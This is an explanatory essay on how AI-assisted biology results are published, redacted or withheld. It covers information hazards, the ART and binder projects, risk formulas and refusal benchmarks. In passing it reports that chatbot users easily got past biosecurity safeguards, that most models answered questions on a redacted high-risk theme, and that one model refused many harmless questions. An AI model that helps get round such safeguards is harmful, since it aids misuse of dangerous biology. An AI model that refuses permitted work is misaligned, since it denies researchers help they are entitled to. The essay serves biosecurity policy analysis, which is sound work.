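# Publishing, withholding and redacting AI-assisted biology results

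## What is being disclosed when AI helps produce a biology result?

Biologists use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict the shapes of proteins, design new ones, search genomes, and plan and interpret experiments. Most of this work endangers nobody. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence (AI), Synthetic Biology, and Robotics Combine to Improve Enzymes* (2026) describes how scientists at a US research centre combined AI with laboratory robots to improve industrial enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. But a small share of what AI systems contribute could help someone cause serious harm, and whoever produced it has to decide how much to publish. The options range from publishing everything to publishing nothing, and include redaction, which means publishing a document without its dangerous parts.

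The AI may be a biological AI tool, which is a model trained on biological data, such as AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. Or it may be a general model of the kind behind chatbots, such as Anthropic's Claude. General models increasingly work as agents: they break a goal into steps, run software (including biological AI tools), inspect the results and change their plans. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes between assistants, which support a scientist under close direction, agentic systems, which carry a computational project through many steps, and self-driving laboratories, which also choose and run physical experiments. More autonomous systems write more of the project's record. An AI-assisted biology output is anything the system contributes to that record, whether a sequence, a design, a protocol, an analysis, a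 figure, an agent's report or a transcript.

### One project, many outputs

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a harmless project that produced nearly every kind of output. The company asked Claude to design minibinders, small proteins that bind tightly to a chosen target protein. Designing them is an early step in some drug development. Staff gave Claude a long prompt, internet access and computing power, but no further scientific guidance. In sessions of 24 or 48 hours, Claude chose which part of each target to bind, ran publicly available specialist design models, and picked the candidates. Two outside companies made the proteins and tested them.

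| Output | In the binder project | What a reader gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | 354 of 1,320 designs bound, covering 14 of 15 targets | Knowledge that the task is feasible, and how often it works |
| Designed sequences | The amino-acid sequence of each binder | Exactly what to make, with no need to understand the design |
| Protocol | The steps for producing the proteins and measuring binding | A way to turn a sequence into a tested protein |
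| Code and model weights | Public design models; Claude's own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) stay with Anthropic | The means to produce more designs |
| Prompts | Instructions of about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) | A way to start a similar project |
| Agent transcripts | The record of each session | The choices, dead ends and corrections between prompt and result |
| Figures and their data | Success rates, binding strengths, predicted structures | Which designs failed, as well as which worked |

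These outputs differ in what they let a reader do. One of the targets was RBX1, a small protein that drives the destruction of certain other proteins in the cell. When one Claude model worked on RBX1 alone, 40% of its designs bound, compared with 3.7% of the entries in an earlier public competition. Someone who reads only that result learns that the task is possible and which system did it, but could not make the binder. Someone with the sequence could make the binder but would learn little about designing another. The prompt contains no finished binder, but someone with a capable model could adapt it to targets that nobody has tried. An author who cuts the sequences from a paper but leaves the prompt in the supplement might well be withholding the less useful of the two.

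Failed designs also provide useful information. Tests confirmed none of Claude's 90 designs against maltose-binding protein, a common laboratory reagent. Knowing this saves the next team time and money, and a similar result would do the same for a team with bad intentions working on something more dangerous.

The outputs also appeared in separate places. Anthropic published the announcement and a technical report, and shared its prompts, its computational models of the designed complexes and its experimental data. Adaptyv, one of the two testing companies, said it and Anthropic released the sequences and laboratory results on Proteinbase, an open protein database. This posed no problem for minibinders, but if one of the designs had been dangerous, deleting it from the report would have left it in the database. Anthropic published these results while keeping protein design switched off for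 general users of Claude Fable 5, a more capable model.

Where an output appears affects how it spreads. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), some participants thought code repositories were riskier than journals because anyone can copy and rework the code. Others answered that much of it is hard to run, and one worried more about ready-to-run software packages. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison pointed out that many developers of biological AI tools skip journals and post models and results on their own websites, where no editor sees them first.

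Figures need separate attention because what looks like a picture may be a layered file with labels or data still inside it. Flattening the file leaves a single image that holds only what is visible. Research software, however, is starting to add information to figures. Claude Science, the workbench in which Claude ran the binder project, attaches the code behind a figure to the figure itself. King wants AI-run science to keep complete provenance, a full record of where each result came from. That record lets outsiders check the work, but a detail can also remain there after an author has deleted it from the text.

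### Dual use and information hazards

Much biological knowledge is "dual use", meaning that it can serve good or bad ends. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is a narrower category that covers legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. An American advisory board helped to formalise the label, and US government policies used it from 2012. The National Academies note that such policies focused on laboratories where people handle biological material, while much AI-assisted work happens entirely on a computer. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* replaced the DURC policies in July 2026 and built its rules around other categories, but scientists still use the term DURC.

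DURC describes a piece of research, while the usual vocabulary for the danger in the information itself comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He set aside the harm that false information can do. He divided the hazards by the form the information takes. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that a skilled person can develop without the specifics, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Sometimes showing that something can be done is enough to prompt others to try. In a dangerous project, the designed sequences would be a data hazard, and the one-line finding might still be an idea hazard after every sequence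 had been removed.

An attention hazard is the risk that pointing to a dangerous idea makes people notice and pursue it, even when the information is already public. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, most of them poor, so an attacker faces a long search for a good one. Experts who announce which possibility worries them most shorten that search, even if they supply no details. Concealment can have the same effect, since an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is worth having. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Redaction can create the same hazard, because a black bar shows where the authors thought the valuable part lay.

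These terms classify hazards but don't measure them, and Bostrom expressly left aside how serious the harms are and how they compare with the benefits of openness. Two other terms help in judging the size of a hazard. Uplift is how much a tool or text improves a person's ability to carry out a task, compared with not having it. Marginal risk is the harm a publication adds beyond what available information already makes possible. Reprinting a sequence that has been in a public database for years usually adds little marginal risk, though it may add some by drawing attention to the sequence (the attention hazard).

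### Between full publication and silence

Withholding here means either not publishing a result at all or omitting part of it without marking the gap. The main advantage of an unmarked omission is that it draws no attention, but readers then cannot tell that the evidence is incomplete and so cannot judge how far to trust it. Omissions can also accumulate. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA synthesis company, told the National Academies workshop that during the review of a report on weaknesses in DNA screening, the most cautious reviewers tended to have outsized influence, and material was removed until everyone was satisfied.

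Hazard-based redaction removes parts of a document because they could help someone cause harm, and marks where they were. Readers can see that something is missing and can ask for it or argue about it, but an attacker can do the same and also learns where to look.

Delay changes when a result is published but not its content. It makes most sense when somebody can use the time to fix a weakness. Staged disclosure is a delay of this kind, in which researchers tell the people who can fix the flaw before they tell the public. This has long been the practice in computer security, which calls it coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a biological case. Researchers found that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could evade the software that DNA synthesis companies use to screen orders. They worked confidentially with those companies and others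 to improve screening, and published once the fixes were in wide use.

Managed access gives the sensitive part of a work only to people whose identity and purpose someone has checked. Microsoft and its partners also used this approach when they published their paper in *Science*. A non-profit organisation holds the more sensitive data and code and considers requests for them. The developer of an AI model can give approved users the code and weights, or keep both and let users send queries through a controlled interface.

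A project can make one of these choices for its finding and another for its prompts. An author who withholds a sequence can still release it later, but cannot recall it once others have copied it. Most participants at the National Academies workshop regarded open release as effectively irreversible. This is a reason to take care over the first decision, but not a decisive one, because delay prevents other scientists from checking or building on the work and keeps those who need it for a vaccine or a better screening tool waiting.

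### Hazard, commercial secrecy and privacy

Readers cannot tell from a gap in a document why something was left out. A single sentence in the US policy of July 2026 tells research institutions to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security or the security of research, confidential business information, and sensitive information about individuals. Bostrom's definition covers a firm's loss of a trade secret, which he calls an intellectual property hazard. Judging a redaction requires separating these reasons, because they protect different people.

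Hazard-based redaction protects the public. A vetted scientist at a rival company may be a suitable person to see the missing part, and the reason for withholding it can lapse once a defence exists. Commercial secrecy protects the owner by excluding that rival, whether or not the material is dangerous. *Citrini Therapeutics* (Citrini, 2026), a financial research firm's account of designing proteins with Claude, appeared as a post for paying subscribers, a restriction on access that has nothing to do with biosecurity. Privacy protects the patients or volunteers whose samples and records went into the research, and their claim does not lapse when a patent is filed or a screening system improves.

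AI companies have a particular reason to separate safety from commercial reasons for withholding information, since the same item can be both hazardous and valuable. A well-made prompt for protein design might help a malicious user, and it would certainly interest a competitor. If the company withholds it and cites safety, an outsider cannot tell which reason led to the decision. If the company labelled each omission with its reason, a reviewer would at least know which test to apply.

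### What AI changes

Scientists had to make all these decisions before AI, but the volume is partly what has changed. Designing a binder from scratch has historically taken specialists weeks or months per target, and Claude worked on a whole set of targets in two days. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that the cost of producing a hypothesis is approaching zero while laboratory testing stays slow and expensive. Untested designs will therefore pile up. As Diggans told the workshop, nobody can responsibly make a suspect protein to find out whether it would work as a weapon, so the people deciding on publication may not know whether a design is dangerous.

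The kinds of organizations producing biology results have changed too. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) recounts that the company set up a life-sciences group with its own laboratory only in the spring of 2026. Citrini, whose usual business is stocks, had its team help write the instructions for the project in Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026). Outside laboratories tested 211 designs from that project. By Citrini's account, Claude ran more than 300 sub-agents overnight and sent the designs to the laboratory at the team's direction. A firm like Citrini can produce real biology without a biosafety committee or a staff biologist who has ever had to think about dual use.

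The record can also be too long to read in full. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that Anthropic's enzyme search ran for 21.5 hours without human input and used 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 160 million words, or more than five years of full-time reading, though the count probably includes repeats because agents reread a good deal. The agents filed 19 reports for human review. People can read all 19 before releasing them, but they have to rely on samples or software to review the sessions behind them.

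## How do AI labs decide what to publish and what to hold back?

The enzyme search behind those 19 reports was the first result Anthropic made public from its own biology laboratory, so the company had to decide how much of it to show. It has stated some of its rules, such as which experiments the laboratory will run and which tasks its most capable model will refuse. Outsiders have to infer much of the rest from what the company released.

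### The ART discovery

Anthropic announced the find on 23 September 2026. Its scientists had given Claude a single brief to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters (groups of similar proteins) for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use these enzymes to defend against viruses. Constantin reports that one agent planned and ran each task while a second reviewed it, and that agents opened new tasks as they went. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes and scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins.

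An agent made the discovery during a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme, it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. The DNA belonged to bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic named the system array-associated reverse transcriptases (ART). It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. The row resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists then found in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs, so the row evidently has a function, though nobody yet knows what it is. The team has not shown that the enzyme is active.

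Anthropic first published an announcement and a technical report on its own website. A preprint, a paper that has not yet passed peer review, followed on the public server bioRxiv on 11 October, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). The early documents gave the scale of the search, the order of the steps, the laboratory results and some of an agent's own words, including its remark that the DNA was "spectacular". Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT, reviewed the write-up and called the finding "genuinely intriguing", but he was commenting on its scientific interest rather than any hazards. No journal editor reviewed the first release, so it was up to Anthropic to judge the hazards.

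Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), an unsigned article that compares the announcement with the technical report, mentions no redacted figure or agent report. This is weak evidence that Anthropic redacted nothing as hazardous, because the article is mostly about oversight and credit, and an unmarked omission would have left its author nothing to notice. ART itself gives little reason to redact results as hazardous, since it comes from viruses that infect bacteria and has no known function.

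The other candidates might be different, and the published counts make them hard to track. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), the agents narrowed 3,500 systems to 20, while the technical report counts 19 reports. Rounding probably explains the difference, as it does for the "roughly 950" agents in the announcement. Still, anyone checking whether Anthropic had left out a report would want an exact list.

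Anthropic's stated limits are clearer for the laboratory than for the paper. According to the announcement, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, the laboratory works only at biosafety levels 1 and 2, the lower two of four, handles no pathogens that can infect humans, and has human scientists do all the physical work. Level 2 laboratories elsewhere often handle microbes that cause human disease, so the ban on human pathogens is an added restriction. These limits cover physical work but not what an agent reads or designs on a computer, where the search for ART took place. An agent could therefore find a hazardous sequence in a database even if the laboratory never grows anything dangerous.

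Bot Mutiny also points out that the announcement describes no outside oversight of the laboratory, such as a biosafety committee or an external audit, though Anthropic may have either without having said so. Anthropic did not confirm that the laboratory existed until five days before the announcement, when it told the news site TechCrunch but declined to say what the laboratory was working on. Ordinary commercial caution would explain that silence at least as well as concern about safety would.

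### Open data, restricted models

Anthropic shared the prompts and data from its August 2026 protein-binder study but kept protein design switched off in Fable 5. In its post, Anthropic says it did so because agents that speed up drug research could also, without strong safeguards, help someone develop a biological weapon. It does not explain there why the prompts were safe to release or say whether anyone reviewed them for misuse.

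A prompt does nothing without a capable model, so Anthropic may have thought it could safely publish the prompt as long as it controlled the model. That would explain both decisions, but the reasoning will weaken as other developers' models catch up, because the published prompt will probably work with them too.

A month later, Anthropic released faster code for more than 30 open-source models that scientists use to predict and design biological molecules. *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how Claude rewrote the code, all of which is now public, making the models about four times as fast on average. In the August study, Claude could spend up to $10,000 on computing per target, which Anthropic acknowledged was more than most protein designers could afford. The new code reduces that cost equally for a university laboratory and for someone with bad intentions.

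The marginal risk of this release is hard to judge. The underlying models were already public, so the release makes design faster and cheaper but doesn't make a new kind of design possible. However, cost is one of the things that keeps amateurs out. Judging by the two releases, Anthropic seems to see the main danger in the general model that plans the project and runs the specialist tools, and much less danger in the tools.

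Anthropic also publishes work on dangerous subjects. One target in the August study was a surface protein from a virus that often kills the people it infects, and in October the company published a technical report on binders against scorpion neurotoxins. In both cases Claude was designing molecules that would stick to the harmful one, which could be a first step toward a treatment. A rule against publishing anything that mentions a toxin or a deadly virus would have blocked both pieces of work and protected very few people. But the skill of designing such molecules is general, which is presumably why Anthropic restricts the model even though it publishes the designs.

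OpenAI managed the risk earlier, when it chose which experiment to run. In a study published in December 2025 with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, its model GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard procedure for molecular cloning, which means joining a piece of DNA to a carrier so that bacteria will copy it. Scientists carried out each round and gave the results back to the model. The best version yielded 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA. OpenAI deliberately used a benign experimental system, because a model that can improve laboratory procedures might also help someone cause harm. This made the experiment safe to run and let the company describe the changes to the procedure as well as the size of the gain. It did less to limit what readers could do with the result, because cloning is a general technique, and if the gain carries over to other DNA, it would apply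 to harmful DNA too.

It can be hard to tell why a company is holding something back, as with Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. DeepMind described the model in *Nature* in May 2024 but withheld the code, offering a web server with limits on its use. Many scientists objected that they could not properly check the work or build on it. In November 2024 the company released the code and began giving the weights to academic researchers on request. Its sister company Isomorphic Labs uses the technology to develop drugs, so DeepMind had a commercial reason for the restrictions alongside any concern about misuse.

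AI companies publish reports on misuse partly to warn other developers, and Anthropic's threat-intelligence report of September 2026 covers cases involving biology. Publishing the exact wording that got past a model's safeguards would help other developers fix the weakness, but it would also help anyone who wanted to try the same thing. Even the user's question can be an attention hazard, because it reveals what someone who may have wanted to do harm thought worth pursuing. A company can avoid much of this risk by describing the type of behaviour, how it detected the misuse and what it did about the account, and by sending the exact prompts privately to developers who can use them.

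### Who found ART?

Within days of the ART announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to Bot Mutiny, which draws on reporting by *The New York Times*, Mestre first came across them in 2022 in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. His team called them "jumbotrons" and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but had not published any of this work.

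This was more than an ordinary dispute over priority because Mestre's colleagues had been using Anthropic's Claude models to write code and draft manuscripts. The Irish Times (2026) reports in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that, according to Mestre, they had been sharing their research with Claude. Recul, citing CNN, reports that drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems were in his private Claude account. Mestre told CNN: "It is essentially the same finding." He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and more human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies.

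Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier published work describing the ART system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The first point is consistent with Mestre's account, since he agrees that his team had not published. The other two are relevant to his worry, but they concern Anthropic's own systems, which only Anthropic can inspect.

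Outsiders can check the biology more easily than the claim of autonomy. Other scientists can look for the repeats in phage DNA, and other laboratories can repeat the RNA experiments. The claim of autonomy is about how Anthropic reached the result, and the company's own accounts of that differ. As Bot Mutiny sets out, the announcement says that the scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the discovery was made "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". The technical report describes a first phase without human intervention, and a second in which the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code.

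These accounts are compatible if "discovery" means the moment an agent noticed the repeats. But some of what makes the repeats interesting came from later work led by people. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, whom Recul quotes, noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said that such systems are good at "grunt work" when experts direct them.

To test the claim, an outsider would need the exact brief, to see whether the scientists had pointed the agents towards phages or repeats, and the full record of the sessions, to see how many other oddities the agents flagged and how this one became the headline finding. The agent's remark about seeing the pattern "by eye" is vivid, but Anthropic chose to quote it.

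Another test would be to give the same model the same brief and see what it finds. But the agents ran on Claude Mythos 5, and when Anthropic launched that version in June 2026, it was offering the Mythos models only to vetted companies. This restriction, meant to prevent misuse, also makes the result harder to replicate.

Even complete transcripts would not settle Mestre's question. A model that had absorbed a hint from its training data could still write that it had spotted the pattern by eye, and the session would look the same. Settling the question would require examining the training data and the records of who had access to user accounts. Anthropic could hardly publish these, since they contain other people's private work, but it could let an independent examiner search them. Mestre could help by releasing dated drafts, which would show when his team knew about the repeats, though not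 whether Claude had learned of them from the team.

The binder study shows how to make claims easier for outsiders to check. Anthropic included two recently introduced targets so that Claude could not rely on earlier successes in its training data or online, and required Claude to check that its designs were original. Outside companies tested whether each protein bound its target, a yes-or-no result that does not depend on trusting anyone's account of how Claude designed the protein.

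Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. By that standard, the ART papers could claim too much even if they were complete and accurate.

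Anthropic used more modest language in its next announcement from the laboratory. *Investigating vault particles with Claude* (2026) reported the first three-dimensional structure of a vault particle from prokaryotes (simple cells such as bacteria). Vault particles are large hollow shells made mostly of protein. The company released a preprint with the announcement and described how Claude had "helped at each step". The more modest language may be a response to the criticism, or people may have done more of the work this time.

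### Caution as publicity

A company that says its model is too dangerous to release is also saying the model is very good. Mike Masnick wrote in Techdirt in June 2026 that when Anthropic first limited access to its Mythos models because of their skill at finding software vulnerabilities, some people saw appropriate caution and others saw marketing hype. He thought the truth was probably in between. People in the industry had told him that the tool was good and useful, "but it's not magical".

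The August post on protein design raises the same suspicion. It reports that Claude's top design against one target outperformed the winning entry in a public competition, then discusses the restriction on Fable 5. A pharmaceutical company could easily read that as a recommendation. Anthropic gives the risk of bioweapons as its reason and says that a programme to give scientists access is one of its highest priorities. Until that programme opens, the restriction has a commercial cost, because biologists who cannot use the company's best model may take their work elsewhere. This is evidence that the caution is not only for show, but a permanent restriction would be stronger evidence, since a temporary one can also build demand for the launch.

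The study's figures leave room for doubt about how much the restriction holds back. When the two models worked on all the targets at once, 26.7% of the designs from the stronger model, Mythos Preview, bound their targets, compared with 22.6% for Opus 4.8. Only Opus 4.8 succeeded against TNFα, an immune-system protein that several expert groups had struggled with. The post names Fable 5 as restricted and presents a newer Opus model as the best one open to the public. If general users can design proteins with that model, the restriction on Fable 5 removes only part of the capability. Anthropic could reply that Fable 5 is stronger than the models it tested, and that the restriction covers other biological work in which the gap may be much wider. The binder results cannot settle that, because they measure performance at a single harmless task.

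## What makes a result too dangerous to publish?

To explain why its protein-design prompts were safe to release, Anthropic would have had to compare the benefits of publishing them with the risk that publishing adds. Even a mundane technical detail can add a lot of risk if it is the only thing someone lacks to cause harm.

### Who could use it, and what they still lack

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a way to make this comparison for AI research, and most of it carries over to biology. They ask whether an attacker would have worked out the knowledge or heard it from someone else anyway, and whether the attacker could understand and apply it. Publication helps attackers most when they are in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. A government weapons programme with its own virologists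 may be above this zone, and someone who has never worked in a laboratory is probably below it.

AI can make publishing a result more dangerous, because a chatbot that explains a paper and corrects a reader's mistakes lets less skilled people use it. AI can also make withholding a result less useful, because an agent that could reach the same result from a short prompt lets more people do without the paper.

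A reader who learns that something is possible may still lack the sequence, materials, equipment and practice needed to do it. The harm from removing one of these obstacles depends on the others. If they still stop everyone, removing it adds no harm for now, but it may add a lot once something else removes them.

Authors also have to decide what to count as already available. In a small trial with no laboratory work, the AI developer Reflection tested whether its Beam model gave novices more help than Kimi K3, a model people could already use, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but a small sample with a large outlier can easily miss a real difference.

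A baseline like this can shift over time. If each developer compares its model with the most capable one already available, every step looks small, however far the field moves overall. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that somebody else will publish soon anyway, and want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* similarly argues that each citation of hazardous information that is already public seems nearly harmless, but that together these citations make the dangerous details easy to find.

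Publication can also help people defend against a threat, provided they can act on what they learn. Software companies can often patch a flaw within weeks and send the patch out automatically, so disclosure often favours defenders, at least once the company has had time to prepare. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that defenders can't count on this in biology, since some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against and HIV still has no vaccine. The weakness in DNA screening that Microsoft's researchers found was a fortunate case, because better software could largely fix it.

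### Putting numbers on it

The harm side of the comparison comes down to a short formula:

expected marginal harm = A × (p₁ − p₀) × S

Here A is the number of groups that would seriously try to misuse the result, p₀ is each group's chance of success without the publication, p₁ is its chance with the publication, and S is the number of deaths if one group succeeds. The expected benefit is the number of lives publication would save through defences and ordinary medicine. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against using their framework alone to decide, because defence is the only benefit it covers.

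Suppose five groups would attempt an attack, publication would raise each group's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, and a successful attack would kill a million people. Publication would then cause 5 × 0.0002 × 1,000,000, or 1,000, additional expected deaths. If it would save 300 lives, the authors should not publish in full. The numbers here and in the table are invented, and the table changes one input at a time.

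| Invented case | Groups trying | Added chance of success for each | Deaths if one succeeds | Expected marginal harm | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 2 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Twice as many groups | 10 | 2 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 300 |
| Twice the benefit | 5 | 2 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Most of the method already public | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 50 | 300 |
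| Harm that cannot spread between people | 5 | 2 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 300 |

Doubling the number of attackers or the benefit does not change the decision. It changes only when most of the method is already public or the harm cannot spread. The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any of them doubles the estimated harm, and the input with the widest plausible range affects the estimate most. That is usually severity, since one kind of misuse might kill ten people and another ten million. The added chance of success can also vary by a factor of a thousand, and it is much harder to estimate because there have been too few attempts to calculate it from.

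The same calculation can be used for options between full publication and withholding. If sharing the method only with vetted vaccine developers still saved 200 of the 300 lives and cut the deaths caused from 1,000 to 100, the net gain would be 100 lives. That is better than both full publication, with a net loss of 700 lives, and withholding the method, with a net effect of zero.

The formula doesn't account for publication being irreversible. Suppose the authors think the expected harm is either 10 deaths or 500, with equal odds, and that publication would save 300 lives. The average harm is 255 deaths, so publishing now would save a net 45 lives on average. But suppose a few months of expert review would show which figure is right, and the delay would reduce the lives saved from 300 to 270. Half the time they would publish and save a net 260 lives, and half the time they would withhold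 the result, for a net of zero. The average is 130, so they should wait. The entire gain comes from what they learn, so a delay without investigation would only reduce the number of lives saved.

### When ten groups decide separately

Several groups often hold the same result, or could soon produce it, and each decides for itself whether to publish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this is a problem even when every group wants only the common good. Suppose N groups each have a probability p of wrongly judging a hazardous result safe, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 10%, that chance is about 65% with ten groups and 88% with twenty. Whether the result comes out depends on the most optimistic group, much as the winner of an auction tends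 to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

Better judgement would reduce the risk considerably. If each group had a 1% chance of error, the chance that at least one of the ten wrongly published would fall to about 10%. Errors are also seldom fully independent, because groups that read the same guidance or consult the same AI model tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten always agreed, the chance of a wrong publication would be no higher than each group's original 10% chance of error.

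The simplest remedy is for the groups to share their evidence and reasoning before any of them acts, but explaining an information hazard to the other groups may itself spread it. A group can also correct for the curse on its own by asking how good publication would look if every other group had judged it harmful. Bostrom and colleagues work this out in a simple model where each agent's estimate of an action's value has a typical error of one unit. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but one of four agents should act only if its estimate is above one. Where this is impractical, they suggest that groups keep their own opinions but defer in their actions, by following an existing institution, holding a vote, or acting only if they think a majority would agree.

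Lone dissenters have sometimes been right, however. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may be more likely to remember dissenters who did good than those who did harm, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They also concede that in a field that is too deferential, the unilateralist's curse may bring independent action closer to the right level. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, takes the objection further and points out that people often bring up the curse to stop someone else from acting.

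The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If ten reviewers each have a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless paragraph, and any one of them can veto it, the paragraph will be removed about 65% of the time. At the National Academies workshop, Diggans described a similar situation in which the most cautious reviewers had the most influence. Letting any group block publication would therefore replace the risk of publishing something harmful with the risk of withholding something harmless. A majority vote guards against both. If the errors were independent, six or more of the ten reviewers would be wrong together only about once in 7,000 decisions, though shared mistakes would make this much more common.

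### Sorting hazards into levels

Few authors will do these calculations for every file, so categories they can apply quickly would be useful. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues published three such categories in *BioTIER* (July 2026). They designed the categories for AI models and wrote 542 questions to test which ones a chatbot would answer.

| Risk set | Questions | What it covers | Recommended access |
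|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A very narrow band of the highest-risk knowledge, such as how to obtain the most dangerous live pathogens | Nobody, except specially vetted people who test the safeguards |
| Biomedical DURC | 149 | Methods with legitimate uses and notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists whose institutions oversee them |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including general or well-known facts about risky subjects | Everyone |

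Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the questions, and expert reviewers had to agree on each one. Marshall and colleagues then tested 52 models on them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most cautious, refusing 96.4% of the questions in the two restricted sets, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Most of the harmless questions it refused were close to the boundary. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the restricted questions.

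Marshall and colleagues also redact the name of one highest-risk theme, identifying it only as "CA-1". Most of the models answered every question on it. Readers learn how large this gap in the models' safeguards is, but not what it concerns. Organisations with a record in AI safety research can ask for the data. This seems a sensible compromise, since the developers who could close the gap can find out what it is.

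Authors could use the three sets, with some care, to decide what to publish. BioTIER sorts questions by subject, but the harm a paper adds also depends on how much of it is already public. A developer can reverse a chatbot's refusal policy the next day, so mistakes are easier to undo than in publishing. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries depend on expert judgement, and that they recorded only whether a model answered, not whether the answer was correct or useful. Other schemes, such as biosecurity data levels, sort datasets instead of questions.

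### One published justification

Zhang, Knight and colleagues had to justify publishing an alarming finding in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026). In their study, people with little biology experience worked on biosecurity-related problems at a computer, some with several chatbots and others with only the internet. Access to chatbots raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. (The study's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, so it is larger than the ratio of these percentages.) Almost 90% of the people with chatbots gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

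In an impact statement, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the finding creates a "barrier-lowering" attention hazard, because it shows that a chatbot can substitute for expertise. They published it anyway because they thought hiding the evidence would leave governments and developers unprepared. They left out operational detail and reported combined results.

The decision looks right, because attackers learn from the finding only to try a chatbot, which most would have thought of already, while developers learn that their safeguards hardly slowed people down. But the statement includes no estimate of how many people the finding might attract, and no discussion of whether a private warning to developers would have done as well. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals do. Publishing that suggestion is harder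 to justify because, although developers could use it, it will work less well on attackers who have read it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had an advisory board from outside the research team assess the risks of publishing their laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The board, made up of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, authorised publication. This gives some protection against a team being too optimistic about the risks, although two of the study's funders each had a representative on the board.

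### The case for openness

Far more people want to prevent disease than to cause it, so most readers of a biology paper will put it to good use, and some will find errors or build defences that its authors never thought of. The few who want to do harm still have to make something work in a laboratory, which takes practice that no paper can supply. Restrictions also burden honest researchers most, because they are the ones who follow the rules.

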